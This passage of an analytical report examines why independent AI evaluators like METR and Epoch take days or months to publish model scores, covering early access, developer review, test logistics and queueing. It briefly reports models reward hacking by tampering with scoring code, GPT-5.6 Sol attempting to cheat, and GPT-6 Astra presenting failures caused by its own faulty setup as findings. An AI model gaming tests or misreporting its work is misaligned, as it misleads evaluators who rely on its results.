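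GPT-5's lag of −1 needs a different explanation. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a pre-deployment evaluation of the model, so METR could have had a result ready by 6 August. But publishing it that day would have broken METR's policy of waiting for public release. The same log entry also adds gpt-oss-120b and Claude Opus 4.1, which were both already out, and METR may have given all three the same date. The page went live on 6 February 2026, so METR must have taken the earlier dates from other records.

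Setting GPT-5's lag to 0 does not change either median. Deleting that value as an obvious error would raise the simple median to 15, because it would remove one of the fastest results.

A log date can also be too late. The log lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as added on 4 April 2025, but METR had announced *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of its time-horizon paper, on 19 March. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newest model in that paper. Its lag was therefore at most 23 days, not the 39 days calculated from the log.

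Two other models have scores but no log entry. METR gives old-suite time horizons of 86 minutes for Claude Opus 4 and 75 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4, both released by Anthropic on 22 May 2025. Anyone who relied on the log alone would wrongly conclude that METR had skipped them.

*tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread, gives a rough upper limit on their lag. One comment there discusses scores for both models and speculates about an unreleased Claude Opus 4.5, so it probably predates that model's release on 24 November 2025. That would put the lag at 186 days or less. The formula above can't use an observation with only an upper limit, which statisticians call left-censored. The practical remedy is to find the original announcement.

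When a model is released in stages, it is unclear when to start counting. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations. METR added it to the log 31 days later, while access was still restricted, which seems to be an exception to its policy. METR also labelled the model "early", so it may not have tested the same version those organisations were using.

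The lag is negative if measured from public release and 31 days if measured from the announcement. Including the 31-day figure would raise the Kaplan–Meier median from 15 days to 20, because the curve would then equal exactly one half from day 15 to day 25 and the median would be the midpoint of that range. Either starting point is defensible, but a calculation should use the same one for every model.

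It can also be unclear whether the wait for a score has ended. METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, but warned that the time-horizon result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. A safety team might reasonably treat the summary as the result it was waiting for. But a calculation of time-horizon lags should keep the model censored until METR publishes an estimate it considers reliable.

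Other leaderboards have the opposite gap, recording when they tested a model but not when its developer created it. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, found this gap in data on more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Using the test date as the creation date too would give every model a lag of zero.

Puri estimated the missing dates by finding the first upload of a configuration file in each model's page history, assuming that it marked a training run. These dates agreed with public announcements for the well-known Llama, Mistral and Phi-2 models, but they could be wrong for less prominent ones, because a developer can upload the file without having trained anything. A developer may also revise a model between its creation and its evaluation, so that the date is for an earlier version than the one scored.

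Even with correct dates, the lags for older models would be misleading. The leaderboard opened in mid-2023, so a model released in early 2022 would have a lag of at least about a year and a half, however fast the evaluators worked. An analysis of their speed should leave out models older than the leaderboard.

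## Getting the model to the evaluator

An evaluator can't start testing until it has the model, so the form of access sets the earliest possible date for a score. Access before release allows the fastest scores, but it usually gives the developer some control over what the evaluator publishes.

| Form of access | When testing can start | Earliest published score |
|---|---|---|
| Early access under an agreement | Before release | Usually release day |
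| Ordinary public access | Release day | Release day plus the time the tests take |
| Release to selected users | When the developer lets the evaluator in | During the restricted period, if the evaluator's policy and contract allow it |
| Downloadable weights | When a suitable host is running the model | That day plus the time the tests take |
| Internal use only | When the company invites the evaluator | Whenever the company permits it, if ever |

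### How early access shortens the lag

Early access often adds a step that the earlier formula for the lag left out, the developer's review of the results. Let v be the days that review takes, w the evaluator's total days of work and h, as before, the days of access before release. If the agreement rules out publishing before release, the shortest possible lag is

L = max(0, w + v − h).

Suppose the evaluator's work takes 14 days and the review takes 5. With 28 days of early access, the score can appear on release day. With 7 days, it appears 12 days after release. An evaluator that started on release day and needed no review would publish the score after 14 days, only 2 days later.

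METR's record suggests early access makes a large difference. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and marks each one "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Four OpenAI models in the time-horizon log have a partnership report from their launch: o3 (a lag of 0 days), o4-mini (0), GPT-5 (−1) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (0). The other four OpenAI models in the log have no such report, and their lags were 1, 15, 36 and 55 days.

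All eight models came from one company, so differences between developers can't explain the gap. METR's own priorities might explain part of it, since METR may have sought early access to the models it most wanted to test.

Even with a developer's cooperation, a score can come late or not at all. METR's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also a partnership, but it came out 39 days after the model. Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5 has one sentence describing METR's external testing as consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion about the model's research abilities. METR's list has no report on Mythos 5, so the public did not get a score.

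### How long outside testers get

Developers sometimes publish how long outside testers had access to a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these figures from system cards and evaluators' reports. The table gives the more recent ones.

| Model | Release | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
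| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, with access from 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
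| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Because miclchen gathered these quotations with an AI model and only spot-checked them, individual figures could be wrong. They also cover only cases where someone published a duration. Still, most of the windows are about as long as METR's minimum of one to two weeks, which leaves little time to fix a broken task or make a second attempt.

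Two published standards ask for more. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems. Twenty business days is about four weeks, and only GPT-5 reaches that in the table. (OpenAI gave outside experts longer with GPT-4o, but they were probing the model by hand, which is different from running a fixed suite.)

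An evaluator can have too little time with a model before its release to produce any result. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release. Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop and declined to give a formal assessment.

Starting earlier has its own drawback, because the developer may still be changing the model. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 on an earlier checkpoint, a version saved partway through development. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Testing both lets the evaluator set up on the early version and still score the version people will use.

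### Claude Mythos Preview

The dates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how far apart testing, announcement and publication can be.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic starts using an early version internally |
| March | METR tests an early version during a limited window |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives it to selected partners |
| 8 May | METR adds "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" to its log |
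| 9 June | Anthropic releases a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public |

The February date comes from *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card. In March, a data leak revealed that the model existed, as Fortune (2026) first reported. Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) records the April announcement, when Anthropic limited the model to partners in a cybersecurity programme because it could find software weaknesses.

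The score came 31 days after the announcement and 38 to 68 days after the tests, depending on when in March METR ran them. Fable 5 is a different model, so its June release doesn't count as the public release of Mythos Preview.

Access explains only part of this wait. METR had finished testing at least a week before the announcement, and it didn't wait for general release to publish the score. On 8 May it also released a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, according to METR's list of updates, so it may have held the score back to publish the two together. Or the score may have needed extra checks, since METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours the same day.

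The log describes the version of Mythos Preview that METR scored as "early". According to Epoch AI, there were two versions, an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger one from April. The partners received the April version. The early version scored very close to GPT-5.5 on cybersecurity tests, which led some people to conclude that Mythos Preview was nothing special. METR's score is therefore a poor guide to the model that partners were using by the time the score appeared, and the log has no time horizon for the April version.

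GPT-5.6 Sol also began with a restricted release, but its evaluation came out much sooner. OpenAI gave the model to "trusted partners" on 26 June, as R&D World reported, and METR published its summary the same day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. An outside evaluation can therefore come out at the start of a restricted release if the developer and evaluator plan for it.

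### Open weights and private tasks

An evaluator that doesn't need the developer's permission may still need someone else's computers. Before METR can evaluate an open-weight model, it has to find a company to host the model that meets two conditions.

The host must run the model correctly and reliably. Two hosts can get different results from the same weights, for example if one compresses them to save memory or mishandles the model's tool calls. A low score could then reflect the host's mistakes.

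The host must also not keep any data, because METR's tasks are private. If a host stored the tasks and they ended up in training data, a later model could score well because it had memorized the answers. So METR can't just choose the first or cheapest company that offers a new model.

METR tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, both open-weight models, without DeepSeek's involvement and published its reports 48 and 44 days after their release. It is unclear how much of that time METR spent finding a host. Kimi K2 Thinking took only 13 days to reach the log, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took one. METR had been reviewing OpenAI's risk tests for gpt-oss, which may have helped, though that doesn't mean it had the weights early.

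Data retention can also be an obstacle with closed models. Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs of Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days, according to Outlook Respawn. ARC Prize declined to test Fable 5 for that reason. METR would presumably need an exemption too, so even a model that anyone can buy may be unavailable to an evaluator that keeps its questions secret. Early-access agreements can solve this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions offering zero data retention where evaluators need it.

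### Models that stay inside the company

A model that a company never releases has no reporting lag, because it has no release date to count from. Outsiders can still test it if the company invites them. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes METR's tests of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report.

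Such work rarely produces a leaderboard entry. Leaderboards therefore can't track the stronger models that companies keep for themselves, however quickly evaluators work.

In 2026 some companies began to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company and see some of its internal information. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, that includes at least one internal-only model, for which Transluce can't publish results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with six staff at OpenAI.

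These assessments are slower than leaderboard tests because they cover much more. METR took 11 weeks to assess whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The evaluators examined staffing and computing data and interviewed about 15 employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need this kind of access because testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for dangers that arise during development.

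### The price of early access

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The excerpts require testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and they treat results from non-public models as confidential. A model, including any individual version or snapshot, counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the proposed publication date. Read literally, this means results from an early checkpoint could stay confidential after the finished model comes out, unless OpenAI approves them.

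METR worked under such terms for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the summary, and METR (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidentiality. METR reported that it did not change its conclusions or tone.

METR's account of its gpt-oss review describes one material edit, which was also small. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between a published paper and an earlier draft, and METR (2025) said its conclusions stayed the same.

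In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it wanted to keep other developers from benefiting. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

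Despite the redactions, METR disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same rights. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors also allow for delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, include responsible disclosure periods. Each of these periods increases v in the formula above.

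Apollo's terms are more specific about what OpenAI may remove. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

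Critics thought OpenAI had promised more than the pilot delivered. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors but considered the pledge unmet.

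### Private testing on Arena

Early access can also favour some developers over others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Arena let a few large developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants before its Llama 4 release.

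Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would gradually reduce the error, so the first published score is the least reliable. If the variants differ in quality, part of the top score's lead is real, but the version on the leaderboard might not be the version the public gets.

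Unequal treatment can also affect how quickly a model is scored. Singh and colleagues found that Arena showed some OpenAI and Google models up to ten times as often as the most-shown models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit developer. A model shown ten times as often collects the same number of votes in a tenth of the time.

Extra contests also give developers training data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received under a third. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

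Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and began the study after noticing that their model appeared less often than its rivals. That gives them a stake in the result, though much of their evidence comes from public data that others can check. They recommended publishing every private score and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time.

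Arena disputed the study. It invited all developers to submit more models and argued that a developer isn't treated unfairly just because a rival chooses to submit more. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about favouritism, provided that every developer knows about private testing and gets the same terms. It doesn't solve the statistical problem, because the best of 27 scores is still too high even if everyone can submit 27 models.

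### Speed and independence

An evaluator may accept a developer's terms because the alternative is often a later and less thorough test. OpenAI gave METR GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and a version of the model called "railfree", apparently one without the usual safeguards. Ordinary customers get neither. METR considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks, and called the evaluation "an excellent step forward".

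But METR also warned the public not to treat it as robust formal oversight. An evaluator that depends on a company for access to its next model has a reason to avoid offending that company, even if the company never asks for a favourable result. METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, which removes one source of pressure, but they still depend on companies for access. A developer with approval rights could also approve good scores quickly and delay bad ones. None of the cases above shows this happening, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it unless the evaluator had the right to disclose a refusal.

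The risk is much smaller for an ordinary leaderboard score than for an assessment of internal models. Once a model is public, the evaluator can rerun the same suite on the public version, and other evaluators can run their own tests. A fast score under a developer's terms is therefore worth having for a released model, as long as the leaderboard states those terms and the version tested. The right to disclose redactions matters most for internal models, because nobody outside the company can repeat those tests.

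## Running the tests and checking the results

METR expects the test runs for one time horizon to take about a day. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, so most of that time goes on getting the model to work properly before the runs and on repairs and checks afterwards. Other kinds of test suite are limited by other factors, such as the time people need to grade the work by hand.

### One METR evaluation from start to finish

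METR says its staff first connect to the model and try to understand how it behaves. If the model is unreleased, they also have to set up access controls and debug unfamiliar behaviour in its API, the interface other programs use to communicate with the model.

Staff then try the model on a small "dev set" of tasks, separate from the tasks that count toward the score. They use it to choose a scaffold, which may be a general design such as ReAct or a company's own coding product, such as Claude Code or Codex. They also look for spurious failures, which are caused by the set-up rather than the model's lack of ability. For example, a model might choose the right command but write it in a format that the scaffold can't read. If staff made these adjustments on the real test tasks, they could tailor the scaffold to the test and inflate the score.

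Knowing when to stop testing is hard. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable at the end, so METR couldn't confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

The main test has six independent runs per task, each with a limit on time and on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. (An Epoch AI summary of the method gives about eight runs.) METR puts the total at about 1,000 runs, which fits its older suite of 170 tasks (170 × 6 = 1,020). The suite it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which makes 1,368 runs at six per task. If an average run took two hours, METR would need to do 114 runs at once to finish in a day.

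METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Faulty tasks are common even in an established suite. In the January update, METR removed 15 of the old tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, together almost a third of the suite, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

After the runs finish, staff check whether the model had enough tokens, because a model that hit the limit might have succeeded with more. They also look for reward hacking, where a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, such as by tampering with the scoring code. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the scores. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), AI review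 of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating during the GPT-5 evaluation.

If the searches flag 5% of 1,368 runs, and two people each spend 45 minutes reading every flagged run, the reading takes about 100 hours of work, or two and a half days for a team of five.

The last step is to fit a curve, using the method from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The chance that a model completes a task is

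p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a skilled human, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is one half.

A computer can fit this curve quickly, but a strong model's result depends heavily on a few long tasks. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR has measured human times for just five of those, and the times for the rest are estimates. A few wrongly scored runs can therefore shift the result considerably, so METR can't safely skip the review.

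If the runs take one day of a total of seven to 14 days, doubling the computing power would save half a day, while halving the time for everything else would save three to six and a half days. METR wrote its account before Kinniment and colleagues introduced much longer tasks in November, so the runs may now take more than a day.

### What limits other kinds of suite

| Kind of suite | Example of the work for one model | Usual limit on speed |
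|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 198 questions, 16 times each | Getting a reliable connection to the model |
| Public voting | Thousands of votes | The number of voters |
| Agent tasks | 1,000 or more long runs | Repairs and checks |
| Work graded by hand | 11 pieces of work | The graders' time |

The first row is Epoch's version of GPQA Diamond, which needs 3,168 answers per model. A program can mark them all, and an evaluator can ask many questions at once, so the test could finish within hours if nothing goes wrong.

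More repeats would add little precision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55% over Epoch AI's 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 198 questions, and asking the same ones again doesn't reduce it.

Agent tasks take much longer and cost more. According to Artificial Analysis figures reported in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index. It produced 275 million tokens in all, almost four times the median for competing models. At $40 per million, the output alone would cost $11,000.

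A thousand 45-minute tasks would take 31 days if run one at a time, but seven and a half hours if an evaluator ran 100 at once. An evaluator can therefore spend more money to finish sooner, provided the developer allows that much simultaneous use.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project from 2025, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 each. Fable 5.2 cost about 14 times as much per task, though the tasks were different. At that price, METR's 1,368 runs would cost about $36,000. (AI companies provide tokens to METR, so its own bill may be much lower.)

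Newer models can be faster than older ones. In a simulation by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored higher.

Hand grading is slow per item, but a small set can still produce early results. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model attempted each task once, in its own workspace and without human help, which left 66 pieces of work to grade. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) acknowledge that this approach takes more work than most standard benchmarks.

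The next round came quickly, on 17 November according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Artificial Analysis's article on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the models in the round, has the same date. The round also included Fable 5.2, which already had a statistical score, the ECI, by 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Its hand-graded result came at least six days later.

The extra work revealed a gap between two models that roughly tie on the ECI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. With so few tasks, though, a couple of unusual results could account for much of the gap.

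Larger hand-graded suites are harder to keep up to date. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it has 240 projects, and human evaluators compare every result with a professional's work. If each comparison took 20 minutes, grading one model would take 80 hours.

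The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* published the scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 together. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April and Fable 5 on 9 June, so GPT-5.5's score was published at least 47 days after its release. Some of that delay may have come from publishing scores in batches rather than from grading.

### How many votes a rating needs

Suppose a new model on Arena has n contests against an opponent whose rating is already well established, and wins a share p of them. The 95% margin of error for that share is

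m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many votes.

On the Elo scale, a model that leads by d points is expected to win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its contests. For equal models, a change of one percentage point in win rate therefore corresponds to about 7 rating points. The table assumes equal models and 500 votes a day.

| Votes | Margin on win rate | Margin on rating | Days needed |
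|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 percentage points | ±22 | 2 |
| 4,000 | ±1.5 percentage points | ±11 | 8 |
| 16,000 | ±0.8 percentage points | ±5 | 32 |

A voting leaderboard that required 1,000 votes could list this model after two days, but determining its position precisely would take weeks. If a rival with a well-established rating were 10 points away, the order of the two would still be uncertain after eight days.

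A site can save time by matching new models with opponents of similar strength. If a new model wins 90% of its contests rather than 50%, p(1 − p), where p is its win rate, falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and the model needs 2.8 times as many votes for the same precision in its rating.

The real margins are wider than these because the opponents' ratings are uncertain too. More votes can't correct a bias in who votes or what they ask.

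### Faults that cost days

A low score can result from a weak model or a bad setup by the evaluator, and evaluators often have to run the test again to find out which. Epoch AI has described how errors can arise at almost every step.

Even a simple test has no single standard version. Epoch compared four public programs for running GPQA Diamond and found that they used different prompts and default temperatures from 0 to 1 (temperature controls how random the answers are). These differences mattered little for gpt-oss, a modern model. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain with so few questions.

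Formatting mistakes can matter much more. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would give 25%, because it often didn't give its answers in the required format. An evaluator would notice a score below chance, but would be much more likely to miss a formatting fault that took five points off a strong model.

The scaffold has a larger effect on agent tests. On SWE-bench Verified, changing it shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A standard scaffold allows fair comparisons between models, but a company's own product may better show what its model can do. Testing with both takes more engineering work.

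The choice of API can matter even more. On tau-bench, a customer-service test, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own API and the common OpenAI-style one. Agent tests also need a working computer environment for every task. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems.

Hosts were the largest source of variation in Epoch's tests of open-weight models. Some refused requests when too many arrived, and others returned empty or shortened answers. Several set token limits too low for gpt-oss-120b to finish its reasoning. One way of connecting to Amazon's service didn't pass the reasoning effort setting to gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

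The hosts were noticeably worse at running GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than the established Qwen3. Evaluators who want to publish first therefore have to test a model when its hosting is least reliable. They can compare a host with the developer's own service, but that service often has weaker data protection. Epoch considers this trial and error one of the main reasons evaluations of open models take so long.

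A time limit that suited older models could also cut off a slow model before it finishes. Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to begin an answer in the figures that O'Shei reports, and requests in Epoch's host tests timed out after ten minutes by default.

Epoch normally makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a score on its public hub, so an unreliable host delays the score rather than making it wrong.

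### Ways to finish sooner

#### Shared software

The UK AI Security Institute developed Inspect, open-source software for running AI evaluations. With shared software, evaluators don't each have to build and debug the same basic tools. Epoch uses Inspect to run its own tests. Epoch could use existing implementations of GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 with light changes, but had to write its own implementation of FrontierMath.

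The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reported that its shared software cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines.

Changing the testing software can also change scores. In January 2026, METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, and tested five models on the old tasks with both. With the move to Inspect, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Both o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better under Vivaria. On the new tasks, the difference for o3 was only three minutes, and all these changes were small compared with the error ranges.

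A bigger worry is that a fault in shared software could affect several leaderboards at once. Their scores would agree, and readers could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation.

#### Smaller question sets

Researchers can study how earlier models answered a long test, pick the questions that best predict the total score, and give a new model only those. *tinyBenchmarks*, a 2024 paper by Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues, reduced MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, to 100. Its estimates of the full score were off by about 2 percentage points on average. For a model that gets 70% right, 100 random questions would give an average error of nearly 4 points.

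*metabench*, a 2024 paper by Alex Kipnis and colleagues, combined six benchmarks into a set less than 3% of their original size. The smaller set reproduced the individual benchmark scores with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points.

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers, so less time is spent running strong models on easy ones. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that this approach gave more valid and stable results on MMLU with one-fiftieth of the questions.

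These methods are least dependable for new models that outperform all earlier ones, which are the models readers most want scored quickly. In 2025 Guanhua Zhang, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt compared 11 ways of predicting full scores from smaller sets of questions, across 19 benchmarks. For such models, accuracy fell sharply and none of the existing methods consistently beat a simple average over random questions. A reduced set is therefore better suited to a model in the middle of the rankings than to a possible new leader.

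Cutting tasks from an agent suite also saves too little time to justify the lost precision, because the suite has few tasks to begin with. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's error range fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Returning to 170 tasks would save a quarter of the runs, or about six hours if they take a day, but lose most of that precision.

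A single demanding task can support a quick judgement. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. A safety team could use that finding, but it doesn't give a leaderboard a score to compare with those of other models.

#### Automated review

Language models can do some of the grading. RAND, a research organisation, tested several automated graders and found that a simple one using a single set of criteria matched or beat non-experts in several cases.

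Expert work is harder to grade. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling* reports that a grader built on GPT-5 agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The grader agreed with the experts less on work by capable OpenAI models. Agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a human's, so the average may overstate how well the grader grades a new frontier model's work.

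AI reviewers can also miss faults in the test itself. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra carry out a pilot experiment on other models, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. METR checks that runs have sufficient tokens to catch this kind of mistake. It uses software to search for suspicious runs, but people still make the decisions about scores, so some of the slowest work remains.

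## Why some models and suites never get a score

A model can stay unscored indefinitely even when each test takes only a week or two. The evaluator may have more releases than it can test, or it may prefer other work. It may also close or replace its test suite, or the suite may be too easy to measure the newest models. METR seems to have had several of these problems at once in 2026. It logged no new time horizons from 8 May until at least early October, while companies kept releasing frontier models.

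### More releases than an evaluator can test

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why a small rise in the number of releases can cause a large rise in waiting time. In the simplest kind of queue, the mean wait is

W = 1/(μ − λ).

Here

- λ is the average number of releases per day;
- μ is the average number of tests per day that the evaluator can finish when it always has a model to test;
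- W is the mean number of days from a model's release to the end of its test, including the test itself.

The formula assumes that one team tests one model at a time, in order of release, and never skips any. It also assumes that releases come at random around a steady average rate, and that test lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short tests and a few very long ones. The formula works only if the release rate, λ, is smaller than the testing rate, μ.

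Suppose a test takes 10 days on average, so μ is 0.1.

| Average time between releases | Mean wait W |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days |
| 20 days | 20 days |
| 12 days | 60 days |
| 11 days | 110 days |
| 10 days or less | No limit |

When a new model comes out every 12 days on average and takes 10 days to score, the mean wait is 60 days. The team has two spare days per model, but these often fall when no model is waiting, and the team can't save them for a busy month. If models come out every 10 days or faster, the queue keeps growing, so the team has to skip some.

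This formula is only an illustration, because real evaluators can test several models at once and sometimes start before release. Still, it gives a mean wait of 17 days for METR, close to the actual mean of 22. That estimate is based on the 18 models with lags calculated from METR's log, which came out over 409 days, or about one every 24 days. The match must be partly luck, since METR chose which models to test and had early access to several.

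Releases also tend to come in bunches. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 all came out between 18 and 24 November 2025. METR had early access to the OpenAI model, but took 77 days to score Gemini 3 Pro and 25 days to score Claude Opus 4.5. A queue would produce this pattern, though other problems could too.

Overall, notable models come out much more often than once every 24 days. Artificial Analysis covered seven between 21 September and 6 October. An evaluator that took 10 days per model would have needed at least five teams working at once to keep up. That was a busy fortnight, but one team would also have fallen behind in April, when Muse Spark, Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 all appeared within about 16 days.

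An evaluator can keep the wait down by testing only a share q of releases. If it picks them without regard to timing, the formula becomes

W = 1/(μ − qλ).

If a new model is released every five days and each test takes 10 days, an evaluator has to skip some models entirely to score others quickly. The mean wait is 20 days if it tests a quarter of the models and 30 days if it tests a third. If it tries to test half, the queue grows without limit.

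Evaluators also have good reason to score models out of release order. When a company replaces a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Sol after a week, few people still need a score for the old one, so the evaluator may move the new one to the front of the queue. If evaluators always score the newest model first, an older model may never get a score, and the average wait can still look short because it includes only scored models.

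### What METR chooses to test

METR doesn't offer its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It tries to evaluate notable releases but can't promise full coverage, and it tends to favour evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously. It also tests some models to answer research questions or out of curiosity.

Of the 18 models with calculated lags, 15 came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The log includes no models from Meta or Mistral. In August, METR's list of recent models without time horizons still had only three models. Muse Spark, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 were in neither the log nor that list, so readers couldn't tell whether METR planned to test them.

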